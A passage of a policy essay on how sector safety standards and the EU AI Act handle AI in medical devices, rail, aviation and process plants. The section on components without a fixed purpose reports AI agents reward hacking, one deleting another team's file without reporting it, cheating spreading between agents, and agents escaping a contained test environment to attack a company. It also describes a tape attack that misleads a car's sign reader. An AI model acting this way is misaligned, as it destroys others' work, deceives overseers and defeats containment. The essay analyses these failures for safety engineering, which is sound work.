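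AI can help with the analysis too. *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* applied language models to the radiotherapy planning system that Court and colleagues studied. The models listed 79 possible failures that earlier analyses had not included. Three were above the threshold for high risk, and all three involved unclear responsibility among staff. The researchers still concluded that the quality of such an analysis depends on the experts who review it.

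But an analyst who has learned the method still needs to know the domain. STPA prompts the analyst to ask why a pump might withhold insulin, and answering well requires knowing that a child who rolls onto the glucose sensor can cause a falsely low reading. An AI specialist could learn that from a diabetes nurse in an afternoon. Fields such as rail and process safety, however, have decades of such facts, many of them learned from accidents, and a newcomer may not know what to ask about.

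The legal part of the reply is weaker, because what counts as "reasonably foreseeable" depends in practice on who assesses the risks. Article 9 does not require a domain engineer on the team, whereas OSHA's rule for chemical plants does. This matters less for an insulin system, because a notified body examines its risk file. But the provider of an AI tool that gives switching advice on the grid does its own assessment, and if nobody on its team has worked in a control room, the risk file may not cover what happens when a line is already out for maintenance.

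## What sector bodies lack

Sector bodies are short of expertise in judging claims about AI performance, and their procedures make them slow to write it into standards. An engineer who knows relief valves thoroughly may still accept a supplier's claim that a model catches 99% of sticking valves without asking which valves the supplier tested it on. AI specialists have learned to distrust such figures, often from their own mistakes.

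### Why a good test score can mislead

Even in published research, test data has leaked into training and inflated results. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University collected reports of leakage from 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. They also re-examined forecasts of civil war in which complex models had appeared to beat an older statistical method. One team had filled gaps in its records using the training and test data together. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected such errors, the complex models did no better than the older method.

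A model can also score well by using an irrelevant cue. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from one system showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other, and a network could identify almost perfectly which system an image came from. Ranking patients by hospital system alone gave an AUROC of 0.86. The pneumonia network scored 0.93 on new images from the same two systems, but 0.82 on images from a third.

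Distribution shift can make a model that worked well at first less reliable. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its Epic sepsis model because it was raising false alerts. Nobody had altered the software, but Covid-19 had changed the mix of patients.

Attackers can craft inputs that make a model err. In 2020, researchers at the security company McAfee stuck a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph speed sign, lengthening the middle stroke of the 3. The camera in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85, and the car began to accelerate. A conventional failure analysis could easily miss this because it estimates how often dirt or damage would make a sign unreadable and doesn't consider an attacker choosing the most harmful mark.

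Finally, a system can perform well on average and still have a high error rate for one group. Researchers at King's College London and other universities tested eight pedestrian detectors in 2023 and found that they missed children about 20 percentage points more often than adults. A driverless train could have the same flaw and still match a human driver overall.

The medical device documents cover most of these failures. ISO/TS 24971-2 warns about bias and irrelevant features, and the regulators' ten principles call for independent test data. EN 50716 mentions incomplete data and tiny changes to images, but only as reasons to avoid AI. IEC 61511 and NERC's standards have no rules on trained models, so a company could comply with either while relying on a model whose test data had leaked. European product law seldom supplies such rules. TÜV AI.Lab found AI-specific requirements in only one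 of the 12 laws it examined.

### Pulse oximeters

A sector standard can miss errors that are larger for some groups of people than for others, even when the device contains no AI. A pulse oximeter estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying by shining red and infrared light through a fingertip. Because skin pigment affects the result, the reading tends to be too high on dark skin, and a nurse may believe that a patient is getting enough oxygen when he isn't.

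*The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, cites a *New England Journal of Medicine* study of patients whose oximeters showed blood oxygen levels of 92% to 96%. The true level was below 88% in 11.7% of the Black patients and 3.6% of the white patients.

Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone with an instrument instead of relying on ethnicity. They tested five devices that England's health service had given to Covid patients for use at home, comparing 11,018 readings from 903 intensive care patients with blood samples. On average, the devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher on dark skin than on light skin.

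That matters because the health service had told patients to seek help at a reading of 94% or less. When the true level was 92% or lower, the devices still showed more than 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of readings on dark skin and 1.2% to 26.9% on light skin, depending on the model. The rates may differ among people at home, who are mostly less ill.

A small shift matters this much because many readings fall close to the threshold. If a patient's true level is 92% and the readings scatter around it with a standard deviation of 2 points, about 16% of them will be above 94%. If the device also reads 1.5 points too high, the share rises to 40%.

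The accepted accuracy test for pulse oximeters, in the international standard ISO 80601-2-61, combines the average error and the scatter in one figure. *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry* gives the formula as the square root of (mean error² + standard deviation²). FDA guidance from 2013 says that a maker should test at least ten people, at least two of them with dark skin, and that the figure for a fingertip device should be no more than 3 percentage points. The table shows how a hypothetical device could pass.

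| | People | Mean error | Standard deviation | Combined figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 8 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Dark skin | 2 | 3 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Everyone | 10 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 2.4 |

The device passes easily, but it would fail if the maker tested it only on people with dark skin. AI specialists who routinely report errors by group would probably have asked for the second row. Lack of knowledge does not fully explain why the committees and regulators didn't. The first reports of the problem appeared nearly 40 years ago, according to Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*, and the FDA must have suspected that skin colour mattered when it asked for two dark-skinned participants.

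The FDA warned the public in February 2021 and then held two expert panels. Healthcare Dive reported that the agency missed its target of issuing new draft guidance in the 2024 fiscal year. The draft, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), came out in January 2025. It keeps the ISO test procedure but recommends at least 150 participants, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups, and evidence that the device performs comparably across those groups.

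The guidance is still a draft almost two years later. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the final version is a second-tier priority, which the agency will publish if resources permit. The AI Act would not help, because its data requirements don't cover devices without AI.

### Components without a fixed purpose

Sector standards start from the equipment's intended use, as stated by its maker. That statement determines which hazards the team looks for, whom it includes in the tests and how often the function may fail. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, has no such starting point. The same model could summarise a control room's alarms and draft a maintenance procedure, and a wrong answer would do different harm in each case.

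A product maker can partly solve this by restricting the model to one use, as the maker of *Prof Valmed* did with medical guidelines. That is harder with an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself using software tools. An engineer could state the purpose of an agent that manages a refinery's maintenance orders, but could not list every step it might take to close them.

Some of those steps may be cheating, a word that AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, uses without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. Developers train many models by rewarding results. According to NIST, the US standards and measurement agency, this training can settle on unintended solutions that earn a high reward, known as "reward hacking".

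Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the testing company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without filing a report.

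| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google DeepMind) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google DeepMind) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 62.8% |

These estimates are rough. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself but sells private ones to AI developers.

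Gray Swan chose the scenarios, and they are not a sample of the work in any particular plant. A safety engineer would therefore be mistaken to read 0.8% as one failure in 125 demands, which is in the SIL 2 band. Even if the rate applied to a plant, an agent that handled 500 maintenance orders a week would cheat on about four of them.

Adding more agents may not help, because agents that can see each other's work are not independent safeguards. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents built on six models. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated without an example to copy. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. At these rates, two agents would both cheat on about 31% of tasks, compared with about 11% if each cheated a third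 of the time independently. Catching the first cheat is not enough either, since 34% of agents cheated after seeing one that an AI reviewer had rejected.

Agents can also break through safeguards that engineers rely on. Faisal reports that, in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber security test escaped the offline environment meant to contain them and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. A hazard analysis that counts a separate network as protection would have to allow for such an escape.

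TR 5469 briefly discusses reward hacking in systems that learn from their surroundings, but it is a report for all industries and sets no requirements. None of the sector standards for medical devices, rail, process safety or power seems to have a requirement aimed at reward hacking. The draft rail guidance covers AI that generates code and AI that generates test cases, and an agent doing both could write tests that its own faulty code passes. An independent assessor might catch this by reading the tests as well as the results. According to Taylor, the FDA has made draft advice on generative AI one of its top priorities for the coming year.

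### Years to write, days between models

Most of the AI texts in these industries took years to write.

| Text | Start | Latest stage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA guidance on change control plans | Framework proposed, April 2019 | Current version, 2025 | About 6 years |
| Medical AI risk guidance | American report, March 2023 | International version, June 2026 | 3 years 3 months |
| Amendment to the rail software standard | Standard dated November 2023 | Publication planned for April 2027 | 3 years 5 months |
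| Requirements for AI in functional safety (TS 22440) | Split into three parts, May 2024 | Still a draft in October 2026 | 2 years 5 months so far |
| AI Act standard on quality management | Committee set up, June 2021 | Legal effect, October 2026 | 5 years 4 months |
| NERC standards for data centres | Project authorised, March 2026 | Sent to FERC, November 2026 | 8 months |

Meanwhile, Gray Swan lists five models from two developers dated between 10 and 18 November 2026. The medical guidance shows the effect of the delay. ISO published it more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, but it excludes the kind of model ChatGPT runs on.

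The comparison is a little unfair to the committees. Industrial equipment doesn't use every new model, and some rules work for any model, such as a requirement that test scans come from hospitals that supplied no training data. Standards go out of date much faster when they name particular techniques or describe what AI can do. The cross-cutting committee was also slow, so taking the work away from the sectors would not obviously speed it up. NERC moved faster, with existing guidance to build on and a deadline from FERC.

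### Who sits on the committees and who pays

The companies that must follow sector rules also write much of them, as at NERC, or fund the writing, as at CCPS. They know the equipment, but they also pay for whatever the rules require.

Regulatory capture occurs when a rule-maker serves the firms it regulates at the public's expense. The clearest warning sign in the four industries is in the power industry, where NERC's board had to use a safeguard to finish two standards in 2024 because companies could not agree on them through the ordinary process.

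The evidence elsewhere is weaker. Oximeter makers saved money because a test on ten people is much cheaper than one on 150, but that does not prove they blocked a stricter test. In rail, the committee kept its advice against AI in this year's draft amendment, so it is unlikely to be serving suppliers eager to sell AI. But the advice may suit established makers of conventional signalling, because it puts newcomers whose products depend on AI at a disadvantage.

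Cross-cutting committees have similar problems. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI and found that participation and influence were uneven in the committees writing the AI Act's standards. Kilian runs an AI testing company where Ebel also works, so both have an interest in how the standards turn out, but small-business groups make the same complaint about standards in general. Giving more of the work to cross-cutting committees would probably shift influence from equipment makers to large technology companies without giving the public much more.

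### AI skills among regulators

A regulator needs staff who can tell whether a company's evidence about a model is sound. The best-documented shortage of AI expertise is at the notified bodies that assess medical devices. There is less evidence on whether government regulators have the same problem.

One small sign of what sector bodies lack comes from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road. Its *Digital Safety Strategy and Strategic Risk Chapter Development* (2025) is a tender notice for consultants to help develop its strategy on digital systems and emerging technologies. The work was meant to shape the regulation of a whole industry, but its estimated value was £25,000 before tax, and it was to take about ten weeks. At an assumed £1,000 a day, that would buy 25 days of one consultant's time.

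This does not prove that the regulator lacks AI skills. Public bodies often hire consultants, the strategy covers much more than AI, and the regulator's own staff may have done most of the work. The number of its staff who can examine a model's training data would be far better evidence.

### The case for waiting and for borrowing expertise

The one real advantage of slow committees is that bad methods have time to fail before anyone makes them compulsory. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against inputs crafted to fool a model, all of which a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them mainly hid the information that attackers normally use, without making the model much harder to fool. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. If a rail committee had written one of these defences into a standard that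 year, suppliers might still have to pay to implement it.

Waiting to write a standard helps to weed out poor methods only if somebody tests the methods in the meantime, as the safe.trAIn project did for driverless trains. The need to wait for proven methods doesn't excuse the delay over oximeters, because testing them on more people with dark skin requires no unproven technology.

Sector bodies can also hire or borrow the knowledge they lack. TÜV SÜD has recruited AI specialists, and ISO and IEC had AI specialists and safety engineers write TS 22440 together. For its oximeter draft, the FDA commissioned studies with the University of California San Francisco and Stanford University, and it adopted a ten-shade skin scale. It supports that choice by citing research on skin-tone measures for AI and on labelling skin tone to check machine learning for fairness, so methods from AI research may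 improve a device that contains no AI.

Sector bodies should be able to borrow the expertise they need to handle data leakage, reliance on irrelevant cues and the other failures of ordinary trained models. These failures are few and much the same in every industry, so a data scientist who joins a rail committee already knows most of them. Borrowing should help less with AI agents, because AI specialists do not yet have a reliable way to stop them from cheating.

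## How the two kinds of rule can be coordinated

The rules for a product that contains AI should draw on both AI specialists, who know how test scores can be misleading, and domain engineers, who know how people get hurt in their field. Legislators can arrange this in four main ways: apply both a general AI law and the sector's own law in full, have the sector's regulator write the general requirements into its rules, split the rules into a general core and sector profiles, or pass no general law and leave AI to existing regulators.

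A good arrangement would cover every serious hazard without making firms prove the same thing twice. It would also keep up with the technology and treat similar AI the same way across industries. These aims conflict, since rules that suit every industry take a long time to agree on and fit no product exactly.

### Both laws in full

The EU uses this arrangement for medical devices, lifts and the other products in Section A. Its main advantage is that it covers AI in these products without amendments to each sector's law. For example, once the AI Act's requirements apply, the maker of a lift with high-risk AI will have to examine the AI's training data, even though the Lifts Directive doesn't mention software.

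The usual complaint about the AI Act is that it duplicates product law. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper supported by the technology trade association CCIA Europe, lists double burdens and overlapping enforcement among the Act's faults. The EU's legislators disagree in the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They maintain that the Act adds to product law without duplicating it, because it deals with risks specific to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour and attacks. Their argument is nearly right for lifts but less so for medical devices, whose makers already have to manage risk and run a quality system.

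The arrangement is also slower than it looks, because every industry depends on the same committee for harmonised standards. A delay in that committee's work holds up lifts, toys and medical devices at the same time.

### Aviation writes the general requirements into its own rules

Aviation, like rail, is in Section B. Article 108 of the AI Act requires the Commission to take the Act's technical requirements into account when it makes aviation rules on AI safety components. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is drafting those rules. Its terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, divide the work into four tasks. EASA first proposes a general framework that responds to the AI Act, then writes general guidance on how to comply. It then adapts the rules for the fields that Article 108 covers, and finally those for other fields, such as aerodromes. The list of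 rules to amend has 17 entries, from airworthiness to ground handling.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | EASA publishes guidance on AI that assists people or works alongside them |
| August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force, with Article 108 |
| November 2025 | EASA publishes its first proposal, on the general framework |
| March 2026 | Public comments close |
| June 2026 | EASA proposes guidance on more kinds of AI, including advanced automation |
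| July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus adds the instruction in Article 108 to seven more articles of aviation law |
| Still to come in September 2026 | EASA's replies to the comments, and a second proposal for individual fields |

The July amendment corrected an omission in the original Article 108, which did not cover every part of aviation law under which the Commission might make rules on AI. Such omissions are easy to make when legislators spread one set of requirements across many texts.

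EASA (2026) sorts AI by how much it leaves to people. At Level 1 it assists them, at Level 2 it acts under their oversight, and at Level 3 it may operate with little or no human intervention. The first proposal covers Levels 1 and 2. A cockpit system that helps a crew organise information and compare options would probably be Level 1. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, describes such a system among the finalists in a competition EASA held in September.

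EASA also has a sensible rule for AI tools that approved organisations use. If someone fully and independently verifies a tool's output, the tool may need no approval of its own. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such a check, the organisation should qualify the tool to a level that matches the risk. For example, an AI tool that searches inspection reports for signs of cracks may need no qualification if a mechanic still reads every report, but it needs qualification if the mechanic reads only the reports it flags. Full verification is hard to ensure, because the mechanic, like the radiologist who trusts an AI's queue, may only skim the unflagged reports.

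### What the aviation industry's standard adds

EASA's proposal sets out what an applicant has to show about AI, and an industry standard is meant to explain how to develop a model that meets those requirements. Two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write that standard. The draft is numbered ARP6983 at SAE and ED-324 at EUROCAE.

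Existing aviation standards expect engineers to trace each piece of source code back to a requirement, which nobody can do for a trained model. SAE International & EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, describes the committee's solution, in which engineers draw a boundary around the model and the data processing it needs and treat everything inside as one unit. Outside the boundary, they work as before, assessing what happens if the function fails and setting requirements for the unit's performance and data. Inside it, they follow new objectives for training and testing, which are stricter when the consequences of failure are more serious.

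The first edition of the aviation standard deliberately covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use. Aviation grades functions from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it has no effect on safety. The standard goes no higher than level C, so a developer can't use it if the hazard assessment calls for A or B. This is more helpful than the rail standard, which advises against machine learning at every safety integrity level (SIL), because a supplier of a less critical function can see what it has to do.

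The draft leaves out security and human factors, for which EUROCAE plans separate reports. It also does not seem to settle what correctness means for a model. The presentation describes a finished model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or neither, but also equates safety in machine learning with meeting set performance thresholds. A model that misses one runway obstacle in 1,000 could meet its threshold and still be wrong about that obstacle.

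Progress has been slow. SAE's first ballot, which ended in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's WG-114 now gives the target as 31 December 2026, more than seven years after the committee began.

Aviation is a good model for the quality of rules but not for the speed of writing them. More than two years after the AI Act entered into force, EASA has yet to propose the rules for individual fields, and Article 108 sets no deadline. Few other sectors could easily copy the approach, because EASA is a specialist agency with its own research programme on machine learning. Machinery, for example, has no equivalent agency and depends on the Commission.

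### A common core with sector profiles

In *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, Bisconti and Galisai (2026) propose a more systematic division of work. General standards would specify the process, the documents and the types of test for all AI. Each sector would write a profile that sets the operating conditions and the pass marks. For example, a general standard on robustness might describe how to test a model on unfamiliar inputs. The profile for a clinical tool would set the minimum share of sick patients the tool must detect, and the profile for trains would set different conditions and a different limit for the same test.

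Bisconti and Galisai reason that a general committee cannot choose a meaningful pass mark for every industry, while sectors gain little from inventing separate test methods. With shared methods, one laboratory could test a model for a hospital and another for a railway using much of the same software. They also suggest a practical definition of a repeatable test. Two runs of a model may give different outputs, so laboratories should check that the measured property, such as the share of people a camera misses, stays within stated limits when they vary the hardware or the random settings.

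Parts of the core already exist or are under way. EN 18286 covers quality management. The draft standard on accuracy and robustness, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, includes a method for adapting its general requirements to particular fields. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request joint standards for the AI Act and product laws. EASA is using a similar structure within aviation.

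The proposal has two weaknesses. First, somebody has to write the profiles, and the rail committee has already declined to set requirements for AI. Without a profile, a firm that followed the core would have documents and test results but no limit to compare them with. Second, as Bisconti and Galisai acknowledge, each authority may assume the other is responsible for a particular control. They recommend cross-training and cooperation, but a written list assigning every control to one authority would be a stronger remedy.

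### Existing regulators without a general law

Britain's 2023 white paper asked existing regulators to apply five principles, including safety, transparency and fairness, in their own fields. The government did not put the principles into law. The rail regulator's action plan and the Health and Safety Executive's policy follow this approach. The United States has reached a similar position, largely because Congress has passed no general law on AI in products. The FDA, OSHA and FERC use their existing powers, and some states have passed their own AI laws.

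A capable regulator can move early under this arrangement. The FDA proposed its framework for planned changes to AI devices in April 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. Firms also avoid a second set of duties. But coverage depends on each regulator's interest and expertise. An American maker of diagnostic software has detailed advice on test data, while a chemical company that builds its own reactor model has almost none. Two British regulators could also ask for quite different evidence about the same camera, depending on whether it monitors a railway track or a factory floor.

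### South Korea lets compliance with one law count for another

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, is a general law that allows for sector rules. It covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as medical devices, energy, nuclear power and transport. The firms responsible must manage risks, explain the AI's results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, keep people in charge and document these steps. Under Article 34, a firm that has taken equivalent measures under another law counts as having met these duties, on terms that the government sets by decree. For example, a maker of CT software that already manages its risks under Korean medical device law should not have to prove this again.

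In the EU, by contrast, device makers have to wait for the Commission to decide which of the AI Act's duties it will limit. Korea's approach is simpler, but it depends heavily on how "equivalent" is interpreted. Two laws may both require risk management while only one covers unrepresentative training data. A mistake about equivalence matters less in Korea, because the general duties there are broad and require less detailed evidence than the AI Act does. The EU could lose more protection if it copied the clause without carefully comparing the duties.

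### A driverless forklift in a chemical warehouse

A hypothetical driverless forklift shows what each arrangement would leave unchecked. The forklift runs on a battery and moves drums of solvent. Its trained models use cameras to follow a route, pick up pallets and stop for people, and it receives orders over a radio link.

EU workplace law requires the company to divide the warehouse into zones according to how often flammable vapour may be present. Vapour is likely from time to time in normal operation in zone 1, while in zone 2 it is unlikely and would not last long. A notified body must examine an electric truck for zone 1, but the maker can certify a truck for zone 2 itself. The company buys the cheaper zone 2 truck, but the truck's route passes a drum-filling station in zone 1.

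The navigation model now has a safety role that its maker may not know about, because it keeps a possible source of ignition out of the vapour. If it kept trucks out of zone 1 on 99.9% of passes, a truck that passed the filling station 200 times a day would still enter the zone about once every five days.

The table is based on the assumption that authorities read the machinery rules broadly, so a notified body has to examine the model that detects people. Under the narrower reading, which excludes models that no longer learn, the maker could assess that model without a notified body.

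| Arrangement | Who checks that the truck stops for people | Who checks that it stays out of zone 1 | What nobody has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both laws in full | A notified body, under machinery law and the AI Act | The company, in its hazard study | The model's position errors against this site's zone map |
| Sector law absorbs the requirements | A notified body, under machinery law, once the Commission has added AI requirements | The company | The same |
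| Core with profiles | A notified body, against a limit in the machinery profile | The maker and the company, if a profile covers zone boundaries | The same, if each committee leaves the boundary to the other |
| Existing regulators, as in Britain | The maker, with the Health and Safety Executive able to inspect | The company, with the same regulator able to inspect | Whether the training data represent the site |

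In the first two rows, the maker knows the position error but has never seen the zone map, while the company has the map but may not know the error. Radio law doesn't help, because it mainly covers issues such as interference.

Britain does better here than its lack of AI rules suggests. The Health and Safety Executive enforces the law on workplace machinery, explosive atmospheres and major-accident sites, so a single inspector could compare the error with the map. But the inspector may not visit until the truck has been running for months, and no specific rule requires the maker to keep records of its training data. In the United States, OSHA's rule on industrial trucks specifies which types may enter hazardous areas, but much of it concerns driver training. Korea's list of high-impact fields probably doesn't cover warehouse forklifts.

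In the EU, it would be unclear how the AI Act applies to the more expensive truck. The law on explosive atmospheres is still in Section A and would require a notified body for a zone 1 truck, while machinery is now in Section B. Both laws cover the truck, and the AI that stops it for people is a safety component. On a literal reading, the AI Act would apply directly through the explosive atmospheres law and only indirectly through the machinery law, and the Digital Omnibus has no rule on which prevails. The company that bought the safer truck could therefore face more AI requirements than the one that relies on AI to keep a cheaper truck out of danger.

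All four arrangements could also miss a hazard that arises when the truck stops. Its maker treats stopping as the safe response to any uncertainty, which is right when a person may be in the way. But if the forks have just pierced a drum, a truck that stops with its electronics running will be surrounded by a growing cloud of solvent vapour, and zone 2 equipment is not designed for vapour that persists. A human driver would smell the solvent, switch off the truck and raise the alarm. A process engineer could find this hazard in a HAZOP, but only if the team knows how the truck behaves after a collision.

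In aviation, EASA expects evidence that an AI system works safely within a declared operational domain, the conditions for which its developer designed it. A forklift maker could likewise declare the truck's position error and its behaviour after a collision. The company using the truck could then check both against its zone map and hazard study before the truck starts work.

### When a supplier provides the model

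Suppose the forklift maker builds its vision system on a general-purpose model from a large AI company. The maker can feed the model pictures and record the answers, but it can't inspect the training data, compare earlier versions or see which tests the developer ran and which the model failed. The developer may also have trained the model on published warehouse pictures, which would make the model's score on them too high. The maker needs to test the model on new pictures and repeat the test whenever the developer changes the model.

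Article 25 of the AI Act deals with this relationship, and the Digital Omnibus strengthened it. Paragraph 2 applies when another firm turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, for example by giving it a new purpose, and so becomes its provider. The original provider must then supply:

- documentation that is sufficient to assess compliance
- information about the system's known limitations and failure modes
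- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

Paragraph 4 covers suppliers of models and other components that go into a high-risk system. The supplier and the provider must specify in a written agreement what information, access and help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Breaches of either paragraph can now lead to fines.

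These duties have large gaps. A provider can avoid the duty in paragraph 2 with one sentence in its terms of use clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Paragraph 4 has no such exception, but it lets the two firms decide what their agreement says. A forklift maker with 50 employees has little bargaining power against a company whose model has millions of users, and that company may refuse to supply it.

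The forklift maker may not get even this much. Article 25 does not apply to AI that is high-risk only because it belongs to a Section B product. The Commission has to carry several of the AI Act's articles over into machinery law, but Article 25 is not one of them. In aviation too, it has to carry over only the Act's technical requirements. When sector law absorbs the general law, it therefore tends to drop the duties of suppliers, whom sector regulators have seldom had reason to supervise. A separate part of the AI Act still requires developers of general-purpose models to give some documentation to firms that build on them, but those firms also need access to test the model.

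The frontier AI bills before the US Congress would probably help engineers only a little. They would have the government evaluate the most capable models and let it block dangerous ones. Evaluators might discover general faults that matter in a warehouse, such as a tendency to ignore instructions, but they are unlikely to test whether a model recognises a worker in a hooded chemical suit. Their findings would also be useful only if they reached the forklift maker. Congress could make the bills more useful by requiring AI developers to give makers of safety-critical products a list of each model's known failures and notice before the model changes.

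### Tools that could close the gaps

A law that lets sector rules replace general ones needs a test of equivalence. Starting from the failures that each general requirement should reveal would be better than comparing headings. For training data, these failures include test data that has leaked into the training set, missing groups of people and cues unrelated to the task. The regulator could plant such faults in sample files and ask assessors to review the files under the sector's rules alone. If the assessors miss most of the faults, the rules are not equivalent in practice. The exercise would also show whether the assessors are competent, though it would cost more than comparing two texts.

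On a joint committee, AI specialists and domain engineers draft the same text together. For the forklift, the committee should include somebody who has drawn a zone map. The group that helped EASA with its first proposal included the US Federal Aviation Administration, Amazon, Thales, CAE and Boeing, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. Such a group knows both aircraft and AI, but several members will have to comply with the rules they help to write. Regulators also need this mix of skills among their own staff. EASA advises aviation authorities to consider an internal group with expertise in safety, operations, data, security, law and human factors.

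Shared incident reporting would help regulators spot faults in a model that is used in many industries. Suppose three makers use the same vision model in forklifts, hospital robots and train inspection, and it fails to detect people in hooded suits. If each industry has two near misses a year, each regulator may treat them as isolated events, but a shared register would show six failures of one model. The AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents, but it leaves most incidents with medical devices to the device authorities, and aviation has its own system. A common form could record the model and version, the conditions, what went wrong and which safeguard worked. Firms would be more willing to report near misses if the register kept their names confidential.

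Deadlines would matter most where sector bodies are slow. If the Commission misses its deadline for machinery, no general requirements apply in the meantime, and aviation and rail have no deadline. Legislators could make the AI Act's requirements apply directly to a sector from a fixed day until its own rules are ready. This would give industries that want their own rules a reason to finish them.

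Manufacturers would object that they might have to prepare for two sets of rules and that some general requirements would fit their products badly. The law could reduce the first problem by having the Commission announce a year in advance whether the sector's rules will be ready. For the second, it could let a regulator suspend a requirement that would make a product more dangerous, such as a stop button on a surgical robot. The industry would also have to believe the threat. Legislators have already postponed the AI Act's high-risk requirements once, and companies that expect another delay have little reason to hurry.
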